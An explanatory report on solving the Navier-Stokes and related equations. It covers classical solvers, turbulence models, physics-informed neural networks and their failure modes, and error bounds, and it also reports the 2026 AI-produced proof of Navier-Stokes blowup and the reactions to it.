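# Neural networks for solving partial differential equations such as Navier-Stokes, and how far they can be trusted

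## The equations of fluid flow and how they are solved without learning

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates an unknown function to its rates of change in space and time. The function might be the temperature in a metal plate, the height of a wave or the velocity of the air around a car. Very few of these equations have solutions that can be written as a formula, so engineers compute approximate ones, mostly with programs that divide space and time into small pieces and solve for a value in each piece. A program that does this without machine learning is called a classical solver.

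Neural networks can also approximate solutions. Some researchers train a network to satisfy the equation itself. Others train it on many solutions from a classical solver so that it can predict the solution of a new problem. Most of the interest comes from speed, since a trained network can answer in a fraction of a second where a classical solver may run for hours. It is harder to tell whether the answer is right, partly because "right" can mean close to the true solution of the equation, close to what a wind tunnel measures, or close enough in the one number a designer needs. Nearly every claim about these networks is also a comparison with a classical solver, so this report starts with the equations and the classical methods.

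### The Navier-Stokes equations

The Navier-Stokes equations describe the motion of ordinary fluids such as water and air. For a fluid that does not compress, Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, gives them in components; in vector form they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure (divided by the density, which is constant), ν is the viscosity and f is any external force, such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, applied to a small parcel of fluid.

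The left side is the parcel's acceleration. A parcel can speed up because the flow at a fixed place changes with time (∂u/∂t) or because the parcel moves to a place where the flow is faster ((u·∇)u). Water entering a narrow nozzle accelerates in the second way even if the flow at every fixed point stays the same. The second term multiplies the velocity by its own gradient, which makes the equation nonlinear, so the sum of two solutions is generally not a solution. This nonlinearity causes most of the difficulty of fluid dynamics. On the right, −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure to low, and ν∆u is friction between neighbouring parcels, which evens out differences in velocity. The second equation is the incompressibility condition, which means that as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it.

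Pressure takes whatever values keep ∇·u at zero, and no equation gives its rate of change. At every time step, a solver usually finds the pressure by solving a separate system of equations that links every grid point to every other. This often takes more computing time than any other part of the computation.

To determine a particular flow, we need the equations, an initial condition that gives the velocity everywhere at the start, and boundary conditions at the edges of the region. At a solid wall, a viscous fluid moves with the wall (the "no-slip" condition). At an inlet, the engineer prescribes the incoming velocity. Many test problems use a periodic box, where fluid leaving one side re-enters at the opposite one. Blood in an artery and air over a wing can obey the same equations and differ only in these conditions and in ν.

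### The singularity proof of 2026

Mathematicians have long known that the equations always have a smooth solution in two dimensions. In three dimensions, according to Fefferman's official statement of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, they had proved this only for small initial velocities or for a short time after the start. The three-dimensional question is one of the institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems.

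In September 2026 an AI system answered this question, and the headlines that followed are easy to confuse with news about networks that compute flows. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents, on the order of 10,000 running at once in the group that succeeded, which produced a written proof in about 88 hours. Formalising the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, took another 17 hours. The result is a theorem about the equations and cannot be used to calculate, for example, the drag on a wing.

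The exact statement is in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*. For every viscosity ν > 0 there is a force f, smooth (differentiable any number of times) and zero outside a bounded region of space and a bounded stretch of time, and a three-dimensional flow with these properties:

- it starts from rest and is smooth at all times before t = 1;
- it stays inside a fixed bounded region, and its kinetic energy stays bounded;
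- its greatest speed grows without bound as t approaches 1.

So no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time under that force. This is statement C of the four that Fefferman lets solvers choose from, and a version in a periodic box gives statement D.

The construction relies on the residual, which also matters for learned solvers. The residual is what is left over when any incompressible flow is substituted into the first equation. If we treat the residual as the external force, the flow solves the equation by definition. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up while its residual stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis. When the time remaining before blowup falls by a factor of 100, the core's radius shrinks about tenfold and its speeds rise slightly more than tenfold, but so little fluid is left in the core that its energy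 tends to zero. The residual would still become infinite around the core, so the construction adds small oscillating pulses there, whose transport of momentum cancels the infinite part.

Many mathematicians found the force contrived. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported the view that the problem worth solving has no force. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, proved that the force in OpenAI's construction cannot vanish near the singular point, so removing it needed a different approach. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved blowup with no force, again with a Lean formalisation. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, their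 strategy is to build an approximate solution numerically and then show rigorously that an exact one lies nearby. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, maintains that the written proof OpenAI released in September does not correspond to its Lean proof. This complaint concerns the written argument, and Lei and Ren (2026) have since completed a readable account of that argument in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*.

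Kovac's *What does OpenAI’s blockbuster mathematics proof mean for the real world?* quotes Justin Beroz, who runs the turbulence company ReynKo, as saying that "not much" changes for engineering as a result of the proof. Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac that this is because the equations are an approximation with a certain range of validity, and engineers work inside that range. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that a real fluid consists of molecules, while the singularity depends on zooming in forever. Spencer Bryngelson of Georgia Tech thought the methods of the proof might still have useful knock-on effects, but could not say what they would be.

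Beroz's complaint was that simulation software is not good enough to replace physical prototypes and wind tunnels. A new airliner can take a decade and $30 billion to develop, and he estimates that roughly half of that time and money goes on them. He overstates the problem when he says that designing for lift and drag is "always" experimental, since engineers routinely compute the airflow over wings. But simulation does fall short, mainly because of turbulence.

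### Turbulence and three ways to approximate it

Whether a flow is smooth or turbulent depends mostly on its Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, where U is a typical speed, L a typical length and ν the fluid's kinematic viscosity. Re is the ratio of the time friction needs to spread across the distance L to the time the fluid needs to travel it. Friction damps disturbances when Re is small, but when Re is large they grow faster than friction can damp them, and the flow becomes turbulent. Water in a pipe usually turns turbulent above Re = 2,000. For a car 4 metres long at 30 metres per second, in air with a viscosity of 0.000015 square metres per second, Re is 8 million.

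A turbulent flow contains eddies of many sizes. Large ones break into smaller ones, down to a size at which friction turns their motion into heat. By a standard estimate, the largest eddies are about Re^(3/4) times as wide as the smallest. Direct numerical simulation resolves them all without a model of turbulence, which makes it the most trustworthy source of reference solutions, but the number of grid points grows like Re^(9/4). For the car, this rule gives about 3 × 10¹⁵ points, and storing the velocity and pressure at one instant would take about 100 petabytes. Researchers therefore use direct simulation for simple shapes and modest Reynolds numbers.

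Large-eddy simulation computes the large eddies and uses a formula for the average effect of those too small for the grid, usually extra friction. The large eddies carry most of the energy and depend on the shape of the flow's boundaries. The small ones are much alike from flow to flow, so the formula has a fair chance of working. It is least likely to work close to a wall, where even the important eddies are tiny.

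Reynolds-averaged Navier-Stokes (RANS) models simplify turbulence the most. They split the velocity into a mean and a fluctuation, u = U + u′, and average the equations. The fluctuation averages to zero, but the products of its components generally do not, so the nonlinear term leaves six unknown averages in the equations. A turbulence model supplies the missing relations, typically by treating turbulence as an additional viscosity and adding one or two equations to determine its strength. The result is a steady or slowly changing mean flow that takes little enough computation for everyday design. It is often accurate where the flow follows a surface, but often poor where the flow separates from it, as behind a car or over a stalled wing.

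These levels matter for learned solvers because the reference solution may come from any of them. A network trained on RANS results can at best reproduce RANS. If the turbulence model puts the separation point in the wrong place, a network that matches the RANS results perfectly will put it there too, and its reported error will be zero because it is measured against those same results.

### A classical solver on a small problem

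The simplest setting that shows how a solver works is heat in a rod. Let u(x,t) be the temperature in a rod of length 1 whose ends stay at zero, with

∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x²

and starting temperature sin(πx). This problem has an exact solution, e^(−π²t) sin(πx), so one can see the errors directly. At t = 0.1 the temperature in the middle is 0.3727.

Now put points along the rod a distance h apart and approximate the second derivative at point i by (uᵢ₊₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁)/h². Moving forward by a time step ∆t gives

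new uᵢ = uᵢ + r (uᵢ₊₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁), with r = ∆t/h²

With h = 1/4 there are three interior points, with starting values 0.7071, 1 and 0.7071. With r = 0.4, the time step is 0.025. The first step changes the middle value from 1 to 1 + 0.4 × (0.7071 − 2 + 0.7071) = 0.7657, and after four steps, at t = 0.1, it is 0.3437. Halving h twice, with r still at 0.4, gives the following.

| Spacing h | Time steps | Point updates | Middle value at t = 0.1 | Relative L2 error |
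|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 | 12 | 0.3437 | 7.8% |
| 1/8 | 16 | 112 | 0.3659 | 1.8% |
| 1/16 | 64 | 960 | 0.3710 | 0.45% |
| exact | | | 0.3727 | |

The last column gives the relative L2 error, the measure that most papers on learned solvers report. It is the root-mean-square error over all points divided by the root-mean-square size of the reference solution. This measure is convenient, but it can make a model look more accurate than it is. If a wind blows at 50 metres per second with fluctuations of about 1 metre per second, a model that predicts a uniform 50 everywhere misses every fluctuation and still has a relative L2 error of only about 2%. The average can also hide an error confined to a thin layer at a wall, even though the friction on the wall depends on that layer.

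Three properties explain the good results in the table. The scheme is consistent, meaning that when the exact solution is put into the difference formula, the mismatch shrinks to zero as h and ∆t do, here in proportion to h². It is also stable at r = 0.4, meaning that small errors do not grow from step to step, but this holds only up to r = 1/2. With h = 1/16 and r = 0.6, the formula is just as consistent, but an error that alternates in sign from point to point grows by 38% at each step, or nearly a millionfold over the 43 steps needed to reach t = 0.1. The third property, and the one the user wants, is convergence, which means that the computed solution approaches the true one as the grid gets finer. For linear problems like this one, the Lax equivalence theorem guarantees that a consistent scheme converges if and only if it is stable.

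Convergence can be used to estimate the error even when the exact solution is unknown. If the error falls by a factor of four at each halving, the change between the last two runs is about three times the remaining error. Here the change is 0.3710 − 0.3659 = 0.0051, which suggests a remaining error of 0.0017, and this matches the true error to four decimal places. Engineers apply the same method by computing drag or peak temperature on three successively finer meshes. If the differences between the results shrink at the expected rate, the error estimate is defensible.

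Grid-refinement checks can mislead on coarse grids, because the error shrinks at a steady rate only once the grid resolves the finest features of the solution. Burgers' equation, ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x², is the usual small example. It keeps the nonlinear term of Navier-Stokes in one dimension, and its solutions steepen into fronts whose width is proportional to ν. On a grid coarser than the front, the differences between runs are a poor guide to the error. In turbulent flow, the exact position of each eddy is unpredictable over long times, so only averages can converge. Refinement measures the distance to the solution of the chosen equations, including any turbulence model, and only measurements can show whether that solution agrees with a real flow.

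Practical fluid solvers follow the same pattern with better approximations. Finite-volume methods track the flow through the faces of small cells, so that mass and momentum balance exactly. Finite-element methods build the solution from simple functions on triangles or tetrahedra, which can fit awkward shapes. Spectral methods build it from smooth waves, which is very accurate in simple geometries.

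The coarsest run in the table needs 80 times fewer updates than the finest, so anyone who can accept an 8% error can get an 80-fold speed-up from the classical solver, with no training or data. The saving grows even faster in three dimensions, where doubling the grid spacing in a flow simulation typically cuts the work about 16-fold, because there are eight times fewer points and half as many time steps. Users can also stop the pressure computation early or switch from large-eddy simulation to RANS to save time. A network that runs 80 times faster than a fine classical solver but makes an 8% error should therefore be compared with a coarse classical solver that makes the same error.

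### Reduced-order models and neural networks

Methods that learn from past solutions predate the current wave of neural networks. For example, a designer who has simulated a hundred similar wings can use the results to build a reduced-order model for simulating the next one. The standard technique, proper orthogonal decomposition, takes the past solutions, called snapshots, and computes a small set of basis shapes whose combinations reproduce them as closely as possible. The model represents a new solution as a weighted sum of perhaps ten or fifty of these shapes. The solver has to find only the weights, often by projecting the original equations onto the basis, whereas a full simulation has millions of unknowns.

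In the heated rod example, every snapshot of the solution is a multiple of sin(πx), so a basis with that one shape represents it exactly, and the simulation reduces to computing a single number that decays in time. But if the rod starts from sin(2πx) instead, that basis can't represent any part of the new solution. The model's best approximation is zero everywhere, a relative L2 error of 100%. Travelling fronts and eddies are also difficult because the model can only add weighted copies of fixed shapes. The basis has to grow to cover every position they move through.

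A neural network, which avoids the weighted sum, is a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of parameters, adds another list of parameters, and applies a simple curved function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, to each result. The output then goes to the next layer. With enough parameters, such a function can approximate almost any continuous relation, including ones in which shapes move.

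Training chooses the network's parameters by reducing a loss, a number the designer defines to measure the network's error, such as the average squared difference from known solutions. A computer calculates how the loss would change with each parameter, adjusts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Training may stall well short of the best parameters, and a low loss on the training examples does not guarantee good answers elsewhere. Training also gives the user no single quantity like h that can be halved to cut the error by a factor known in advance.

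## Training a network to satisfy one equation

The loss that guides a network's training can be computed from the equation itself instead of from known solutions. A physics-informed neural network (PINN), which is trained this way, represents the solution of one particular problem. It takes a position and a time and returns the value of the solution there. For a three-dimensional flow, it takes x, y, z and t and returns three velocity components and the pressure. Training adjusts the network's parameters until it comes close to satisfying the equation, the boundary conditions and the initial condition. *Beyond Data-Driven* (Labeb, Sallam and colleagues, 2026) describes this as turning the PDE into a least-squares problem whose unknowns are the network's parameters.

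The residual contains derivatives such as ∂u/∂t and ∂²u/∂x², and a PINN needs no grid to compute them. A network is a chain of simple operations, each with a known derivative, so a program can differentiate it with the chain rule. This procedure, called automatic differentiation, gives the derivatives of the network's output exactly, apart from rounding. They are the derivatives of the function the network currently represents, which may be far from the solution.

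### The loss for Burgers' equation

Take Burgers' equation on the line from x = −1 to x = 1, with starting velocity −sin(πx) and zero velocity at both ends. If u(x,t) is the network's output, its residual is

r(x,t) = ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − ν ∂²u/∂x²

and the loss is

L = average of r(x,t)² over sampled points inside the region
 + average of u(±1,t)² over sampled times
 + average of [u(x,0) + sin(πx)]² over sampled positions

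At each training step, the program draws a new random set of these points, evaluates the network and its derivatives there, and adds up the loss. It then uses automatic differentiation a second time to find how the loss changes with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. A difficult flow can take 100,000 steps, each with thousands of points.

A network with a single parameter k is small enough to follow by hand. Let u = −tanh(kx), a stationary front that falls from about 1 to about −1 and gets steeper as k grows. Its residual is k(1 − 2νk) tanh(kx)/cosh²(kx), so the front solves Burgers' equation exactly when k = 1/(2ν), which is 5 for ν = 0.1. Suppose the boundary condition at x = 1 is the exact value, −0.9999, and training starts from k = 1 with the residual sampled only at x = 0.5.

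At the sample point the network gives u = −0.4621, with a first derivative of −0.7864 and a second derivative of 0.7269. The residual is 0.4621 × 0.7864 − 0.1 × 0.7269 = 0.2907, and its square is 0.0845. At the boundary the network gives −0.7616, an error of 0.2383 with a square of 0.0568. Raising k increases the squared residual at a rate of 0.193 and reduces the squared boundary error at a rate of 0.200. These effects almost cancel, so with a step size of 0.1, k moves only from 1 to 1.0008.

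| k | Squared residual | Squared boundary error | Sum | Sum with boundary error × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0845 | 0.0568 | 0.1413 | 0.6525 |
| 1.5 | 0.1583 | 0.0090 | 0.1673 | 0.2481 |
| 2 | 0.1473 | 0.0013 | 0.1486 | 0.1602 |
| 3 | 0.0385 | 0.0000 | 0.0385 | 0.0388 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More training steps do not move k past 1.01, where the front is five times too wide, because the loss has to rise before it can fall to zero. If the boundary error is weighted ten times as heavily, the loss falls all the way from k = 1 to k = 5 and training succeeds. The barrier is partly due to using a single sample point. With points spread along the whole line, the barrier becomes a nearly flat stretch, where the loss drops only from 0.101 at k = 1.5 to 0.096 at k = 2, and training slows but does not stop.

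### Why training fails

In this example the terms of the loss compete, which is the first common cause of failure. The residual term alone would drive the network towards a flat function, which has zero residual, and only the boundary and initial terms rule that out. The terms must be weighted, and a bad choice of weights can ruin the result. A common remedy is to rescale the terms automatically so that their gradients are equal in size. That would not help in the one-parameter example, where the two gradients are already almost equal in size and point in opposite directions. But when a network has many parameters, there is usually some direction to change them in that lowers both terms. *Simulating Three-dimensional Turbulence with Physics-informed Neural Networks* (Wang, Sankaran and colleagues, 2025) uses an optimiser called SOAP to find such directions. SOAP estimates the curvature of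 the loss from how past gradients varied.

A second cause is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to fit smooth features long before sharp ones. The starting parameters are usually small, so the initial function is smooth, and gradient steps correct its broad errors first. A Burgers front with ν = 0.01 needs k = 50, and the thin layers of a fast flow along a wall need similarly large values. Many researchers now feed the network Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of the coordinates at random frequencies, so that it has rapidly varying inputs from the start.

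The third cause is that a PINN usually trains on all times together, and nothing forces it to get the early ones right first, whereas a classical solver computes the solution at each moment from the solution just before it. For example, the convection equation ∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = 0 moves the initial shape along at speed c. A network can match that shape at t = 0, let it fade quickly and stay flat from then on. Its residual is then nonzero only while the shape fades, but its solution is wrong at every later time.

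Causal training addresses this by multiplying the squared residual at time t by exp(−εS), where S is the squared residual accumulated at earlier times and ε is a constant. With ε = 1 and S = 5, the weight at time t is less than 0.01, so the residual there has little effect on training until the earlier residuals have fallen. Researchers also split the simulation into short time windows and train a new network for each one. Each network starts from the previous network's parameters and uses that network's final state as its initial condition.

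Boundary conditions allow a more direct remedy, because a designer can often build them into the formula. For the Burgers problem above, one can write

u(x,t) = −sin(πx) + t(1 − x²) N(x,t)

where N is the network. Whatever N is, this function has the right initial values and is zero at both ends, so two of the three terms disappear from the loss. Such hard constraints are easy to write down on a line or a rectangle and much harder to write down for the outline of a car.

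### A long run of failures on a standard flow

The lid-driven cavity is one of the simplest tests of a flow solver. Fluid fills a square box, the lid slides sideways at constant speed, and the fluid circulates in one large vortex with smaller ones in the corners. In 1982, Ghia and colleagues published reference solutions, computed with finite differences, for Reynolds numbers up to 10,000.

PINNs without training data did far worse for years, as Hu and Senocak (2025) describe in *A physics-constrained neural solver for incompressible flows without labeled data*. Using velocity and pressure, McDevitt and colleagues got no acceptable results beyond Re = 400. They reached Re = 5,000 by having the network output a streamfunction, a single function whose derivatives always give an incompressible velocity field, but this approach works only in two dimensions. Shukla and colleagues found that training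 became unstable at Re = 2,000. After they added artificial viscosity, one of their two types of network produced a circulation pattern quite unlike the reference.

Consistent with this, *NeuralFlowNet* (Samarasinghe, De la Fuente and Alvarez, 2026) later reported that an ordinary PINN, trained on the cavity for comparison, already produced wrong streamlines at Re = 100. According to *PT-PINNs* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), Pioch and colleagues used PINNs with two standard RANS turbulence models to compute the turbulent flow behind a step at Re = 5,100. The PINNs failed unless they were also given data from a direct simulation.

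Even where PINNs work, they have struggled to compete with classical solvers. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled comparison by Grossmann and colleagues (2024), in which PINNs did not beat the finite-element method on solution time and accuracy taken together, although a trained network could take less computation to evaluate. This is not surprising, because a PINN solves one problem by a long nonlinear optimisation, whereas a finite-element program for a linear equation solves one system of linear equations. An ordinary PINN also has to be retrained if the viscosity or the shape of the domain changes.

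### Stricter constraints

Hu and Senocak attribute the failures at high Reynolds numbers to loosely enforced constraints. Classical solvers keep the flow incompressible and satisfy the boundary conditions to tight tolerances, while an ordinary PINN trades these requirements off against the other terms in the loss. In their method, each requirement has its own multiplier, which grows as long as the network violates that requirement. They also make the residual of the separate pressure equation the main quantity to minimise, and treat the momentum equations as constraints.

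This worked on the cavity up to Re = 7,500, with velocity profiles that match the reference data. Hu and Senocak also used this method to compute the flow over a backward-facing step, where a channel suddenly widens and the fluid separates from the wall, at Re = 800. The points where the flow separates and reattaches agreed with a standard reference to within 0.3%. They also tried the momentum residual as the objective, keeping the same network and way of enforcing constraints but making the penalties 100 times weaker to keep training stable. Training did not converge to an accurate solution in any of their tests with this objective.

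Hu and Senocak tested flow past a cylinder at Re = 40, for which published simulations put the drag coefficient at about 1.53. With a suitable condition at the outlet, five training runs gave 1.534 on average. With an outlet condition that looks equally reasonable, zero change in velocity and pressure across the boundary, the runs consistently gave less than 0.3, so repeating the training from new random parameters would not have exposed the error. Requiring that as much fluid leave the region as enter it corrected the error. The wrong solutions had larger residuals than the right ones, but their mean squared momentum residual was still only slightly above one millionth. Hu and Senocak caution that residuals alone cannot settle the accuracy of a solution to the Navier-Stokes equations.

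At Re = 100 the cylinder sheds vortices alternately from its two sides. This is a hard case for a PINN because a steady, symmetric flow also satisfies the equations. In a real fluid, small disturbances grow until that flow breaks up, but minimising the residual does not by itself push the solution away from it. Hu and Senocak's solver still produced the shedding from a random start, with no added disturbance. For this case they switched from training on all times at once to advancing in discrete time steps, as a classical solver does.

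### NeuralFlowNet and the meaning of a high Reynolds number

NeuralFlowNet, by Samarasinghe and colleagues, overwrites the network's values at the boundary with the correct ones at every training step. Instead of using automatic differentiation for the terms of the flow equations, it evaluates the network on a grid and computes the derivatives with finite differences in two dimensions and finite volumes in three. Training starts at Re = 100 on a coarse grid and moves to finer grids, then repeats this sequence each time the Reynolds number is raised by 100. Reaching Re = 5,000 therefore requires training at 50 Reynolds numbers.

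The errors below are root-mean-square differences from a solution computed with OpenFOAM, a widely used classical solver, divided by the range of values in that solution. Where there are two velocity components, the table gives an error for each.

| Flow | Reynolds number | Velocity error | Pressure error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavity, 2D | 100 | 0.4%, 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Cavity, 2D | 2,000 | 1.1%, 1.5% | 14.0% |
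| Channel, 2D | 5,000 | 1.0%, 3.1% | 9.5% |
| Periodic hills, 2D | 400 | 5.3%, 5.0% | 11.4% |
| Straight duct, 3D | 3,000 | 1.4% | not given |
| Backward-facing step, 3D | 400 | 4.4%, 8.8% | 5.5% |

This is a large improvement on ordinary PINNs, but it is less impressive than the Reynolds numbers suggest. Every case is steady, and the reference solver, OpenFOAM, ran with its turbulence models switched off. Real flow in a channel or duct at Re = 3,000 to 5,000 is normally turbulent, so both the network and OpenFOAM computed a smooth solution that an experiment would be unlikely to show. For the straight duct, the smooth solution has a simple formula, with a maximum speed of 1.5. NeuralFlowNet reproduced that value, while OpenFOAM slightly underestimated it, probably because it had not fully converged. The pressure errors matter more for engineering, since lift and much of drag come from pressure.

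The paper gives no run times for NeuralFlowNet or OpenFOAM, so it offers no evidence of a speed advantage. It describes the three-dimensional cases only as still computationally expensive. Because the residual comes from finite differences on a grid, a classical solver can solve the same discrete equations directly. The network still adds a continuous function that a user can evaluate between grid points, but its accuracy there depends on the training grid.

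### Turbulence without training data

Wang and colleagues computed turbulent flows by combining most of the remedies described above with a network whose layers start out almost inactive and switch on gradually, a design that makes deep networks easier to train. Their three tests varied widely in difficulty.

The first test was a two-dimensional periodic flow at Re = 1,000,000, driven by a steady force. The PINN's velocity field stayed close to that of a classical simulation on a 2048 × 2048 grid. Two-dimensional turbulence lacks the vortex stretching that transfers energy to small eddies in three dimensions, so this Reynolds number is not comparable with that of air flowing around a car. The second test, the Taylor-Green vortex at Re = 1,600, starts as a smooth three-dimensional flow and breaks down into turbulence. The PINN was about as accurate as an eighth-order finite-difference solver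 with 256 points in each direction, and less accurate than the best spectral solvers.

The third was flow between two parallel walls at a friction Reynolds number of 395, which is based on the friction at the wall and half the distance between the walls. The mean velocity agreed well with direct simulation, but Hu and Senocak point to visible errors in the turbulent stresses and too little energy in eddies of every size, which suggests that the network damps the flow too strongly. The test started from an already turbulent snapshot of a direct simulation and ran for only 10 time units. Based on the values that Wang and colleagues give, the largest eddies turn over about once in that time. The results show that the PINN can sustain turbulence for a short time, but not that it would settle at the right statistics by itself.

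Training took 3.00 hours per time window for the first flow, 7.45 for the second and 7.20 for the third, on one NVIDIA H200, a top-end data-centre chip. At the window lengths in the paper, the total is roughly 150 hours for the first flow, up to 600 for the second and 720 for the third. Wang and colleagues did not time a conventional solver for comparison, but they state that conventional solvers are much faster.

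Jiang and colleagues timed both a network and a classical solver on turbulent flow. They made the viscosity and the height of a step additional inputs to the network, so one training run covers a family of flows. They used a RANS model with Reynolds numbers from 3,000 to 200,000. On three cross-sections, the network's velocity differed from the results of Fluent, a commercial solver, by 3% to 6% on average. Training took 39 hours, compared with 632 hours for 441 Fluent runs, and each new prediction took 40 seconds.

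The 16-fold advantage depends on needing all 441 Fluent runs. Each takes about 1.4 hours, so 27 take as long as training the PINN did. If an engineer could interpolate accurately between 25 runs, using five values of each input, Fluent would be faster. The PINN also matched some measurements better than Fluent did, but Jiang and colleagues had used experimental results to adjust the PINN's boundary condition at the lower wall, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method solves the equations better.

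### Inverse problems

The case for PINNs is stronger when part of the problem is unknown. An inverse problem uses measurements of the solution to find a material property, a boundary condition or a part of the field that no instrument can reach. Labeb and colleagues give the example of the heart, where doctors can record electrical signals at the surface of the body but cannot easily measure the properties of the tissue inside.

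A PINN needs only a small change to estimate unknown coefficients. They become extra parameters that train along with the network, and the loss gets another term, the squared difference between the network's output and the measurements. Suppose the heated rod of the previous section has an unknown diffusivity κ, so that ∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂x², and a thermometer in the middle reads 0.3727 at t = 0.1. Only κ = 1 fits both the equation and the reading. An error of 0.01 in the reading would shift the estimate by about 2.7%. With real data there may be thousands of noisy readings and no complete record of the boundary conditions. The user can still train with the same loss by leaving out the terms for unknown conditions, but several solutions may fit the remaining terms, and the network will return one of them without indicating that others exist.

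The classical rival is the adjoint method. It starts from a guess for the unknowns, runs a classical solver and compares the result with the measurements. To improve the guess, it needs to know how the mismatch J, half the sum of the squared differences, depends on each unknown. Changing the unknowns one at a time would take 1,000 extra simulations for 1,000 unknowns. The adjoint method gets all 1,000 slopes from one more simulation, which runs backwards in time and has the mismatches at the sensors as its source. For the rod, this second equation is

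−∂w/∂t = κ ∂²w/∂x² + (mismatch at the thermometer)

with w = 0 at the final time and at both ends. The slope of J with respect to κ is then the integral of w ∂²u/∂x² over the rod and over time. An optimiser uses the slopes to update the guess, and the cycle repeats.

Labeb and colleagues object that adjoint methods are computationally demanding and complicated to program, which is a fair point for someone with an old flow code that has no adjoint version. But each step of the adjoint method uses a flow that satisfies the discretised equations, whereas a PINN can fit noisy measurements by violating the equation a little. Huang and colleagues note that adjoint methods also have an established theory of convergence, and they regard a claim for PINNs on an inverse problem as weaker if it leaves out adjoint methods. The best argument for a PINN is therefore that it is easy to use with sparse data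 and incomplete boundary conditions. Showing that it is more accurate or faster would require a direct comparison.

### Equations in many dimensions

PINNs also have an advantage in principle when the unknown function depends on many variables. A grid with 100 points in each direction has a million points in three dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten, more than any computer can store. A PINN instead samples points at random, and the accuracy of an average over random points depends on the number of points and not directly on the dimension. Labeb and colleagues name quantum mechanics and finance as fields where equations with many variables arise.

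Training can still fail for all the reasons above, and each extra dimension adds derivatives to compute. Some classical methods also avoid grids. For many equations that resemble the heat equation, averaging over simulated random paths gives the solution at a chosen point in any number of dimensions. Ordinary fluid flow has only three spatial dimensions and time, so this argument gives little reason to prefer a PINN for the Navier-Stokes equations.

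## When a small residual shows that the solution is accurate

For some equations, a small residual guarantees a small error, and one can calculate a bound on that error. This guarantee does not hold in general, since some of the PINN runs on flow past a cylinder had a tiny residual and still got the drag badly wrong.

### Residual and error

Write the equation as A(u) = f, with boundary conditions and one exact solution u*. An approximate solution û then has

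- a residual r = A(û) − f at every point inside the region;
- a boundary error b, the difference between û and the prescribed values at the boundary;
- a solution error e = û − u*.

Anyone who has û can compute r and b. Computing e requires u*, which nobody has in a problem worth solving.

A function can have zero residual and still be far from the exact solution. For example, the equation −u″ = 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, with u = 0 at both ends, has the exact solution u = 0. The constant function û = 1 has zero residual at every point, but its error is 1 everywhere because its boundary values are wrong. A PINN's loss includes a boundary term, so the loss would not be zero for this function, but it could be small if the boundary term had little weight.

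Now suppose that û has exactly the right boundary values, and let the equation be −u″ = f. Subtracting the exact equation gives −e″ = r, with e = 0 at both ends. Any such residual is a sum of sine waves sin(kπx) with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Differentiating sin(kπx) twice multiplies it by −k²π², so solving for e divides each wave in the residual by k²π². The smallest of these divisors is π², and therefore

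root-mean-square error ≤ (root-mean-square residual) / π²

A residual of 0.01 guarantees an error of at most about 0.001. Similarly, the largest error at any point is at most one eighth of the largest residual. If the boundary values are slightly wrong, the bound increases by the larger of the two boundary errors.

The same calculation shows that the residual can be much larger than the error. If û differs from the solution by 0.001 sin(10πx), its error never exceeds 0.001, but its residual reaches 0.99. So one network can have a smaller residual than another and still have a larger error.

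### Stability constants

The general form of these guarantees is

size of the error ≤ C × (size of the residual and of the boundary and initial errors)

where C is the stability constant. It depends on the equation, the region and the way one measures size, but not on the network. For −u″ = f on the unit interval it is 1/π². On an interval ten times as long it is a hundred times larger. It plays the part that stability plays in the Lax theorem for classical schemes.

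In problems that evolve in time, C can be enormous, because an early error keeps growing. Suppose two nearby solutions separate at a rate of at most a, and the residual never exceeds δ. Then the error at time t satisfies

|e(t)| ≤ exp(at) |e(0)| + δ (exp(at) − 1)/a

*Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov, 2026) proves bounds of this form for ordinary differential equations (ODEs), where the unknown depends only on time. With a residual of 0.001, a growth rate of 10, a time of 1 and an exact initial state, the bound is 0.001 × (22,026 − 1)/10, or about 2.2. If the solution is of size 1, this bound is useless, since predicting zero everywhere would give an error of only 1. Better training helps only a little, because a tenfold smaller residual delays the time at which the bound reaches any given size by only about 0.23.

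If nearby solutions approach each other, the rate in the formula is negative and the error bound stays below a fixed limit. With a rate of −10, that limit is 0.0001 for the same residual. The heat equation for a rod of length 1 with fixed end temperatures has a rate of −π², which is why the heat equation appears so often in papers on certified error bounds.

### From sampled points to the whole region

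All these bounds require the size of the residual over the whole region, but a PINN's loss includes it only at sampled points. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem for the trivial equation u = 0, using functions that are zero at evenly spaced sample points and rise to 1 almost immediately on either side of each. The sampled loss is zero however many points there are, but the largest error is always 1.

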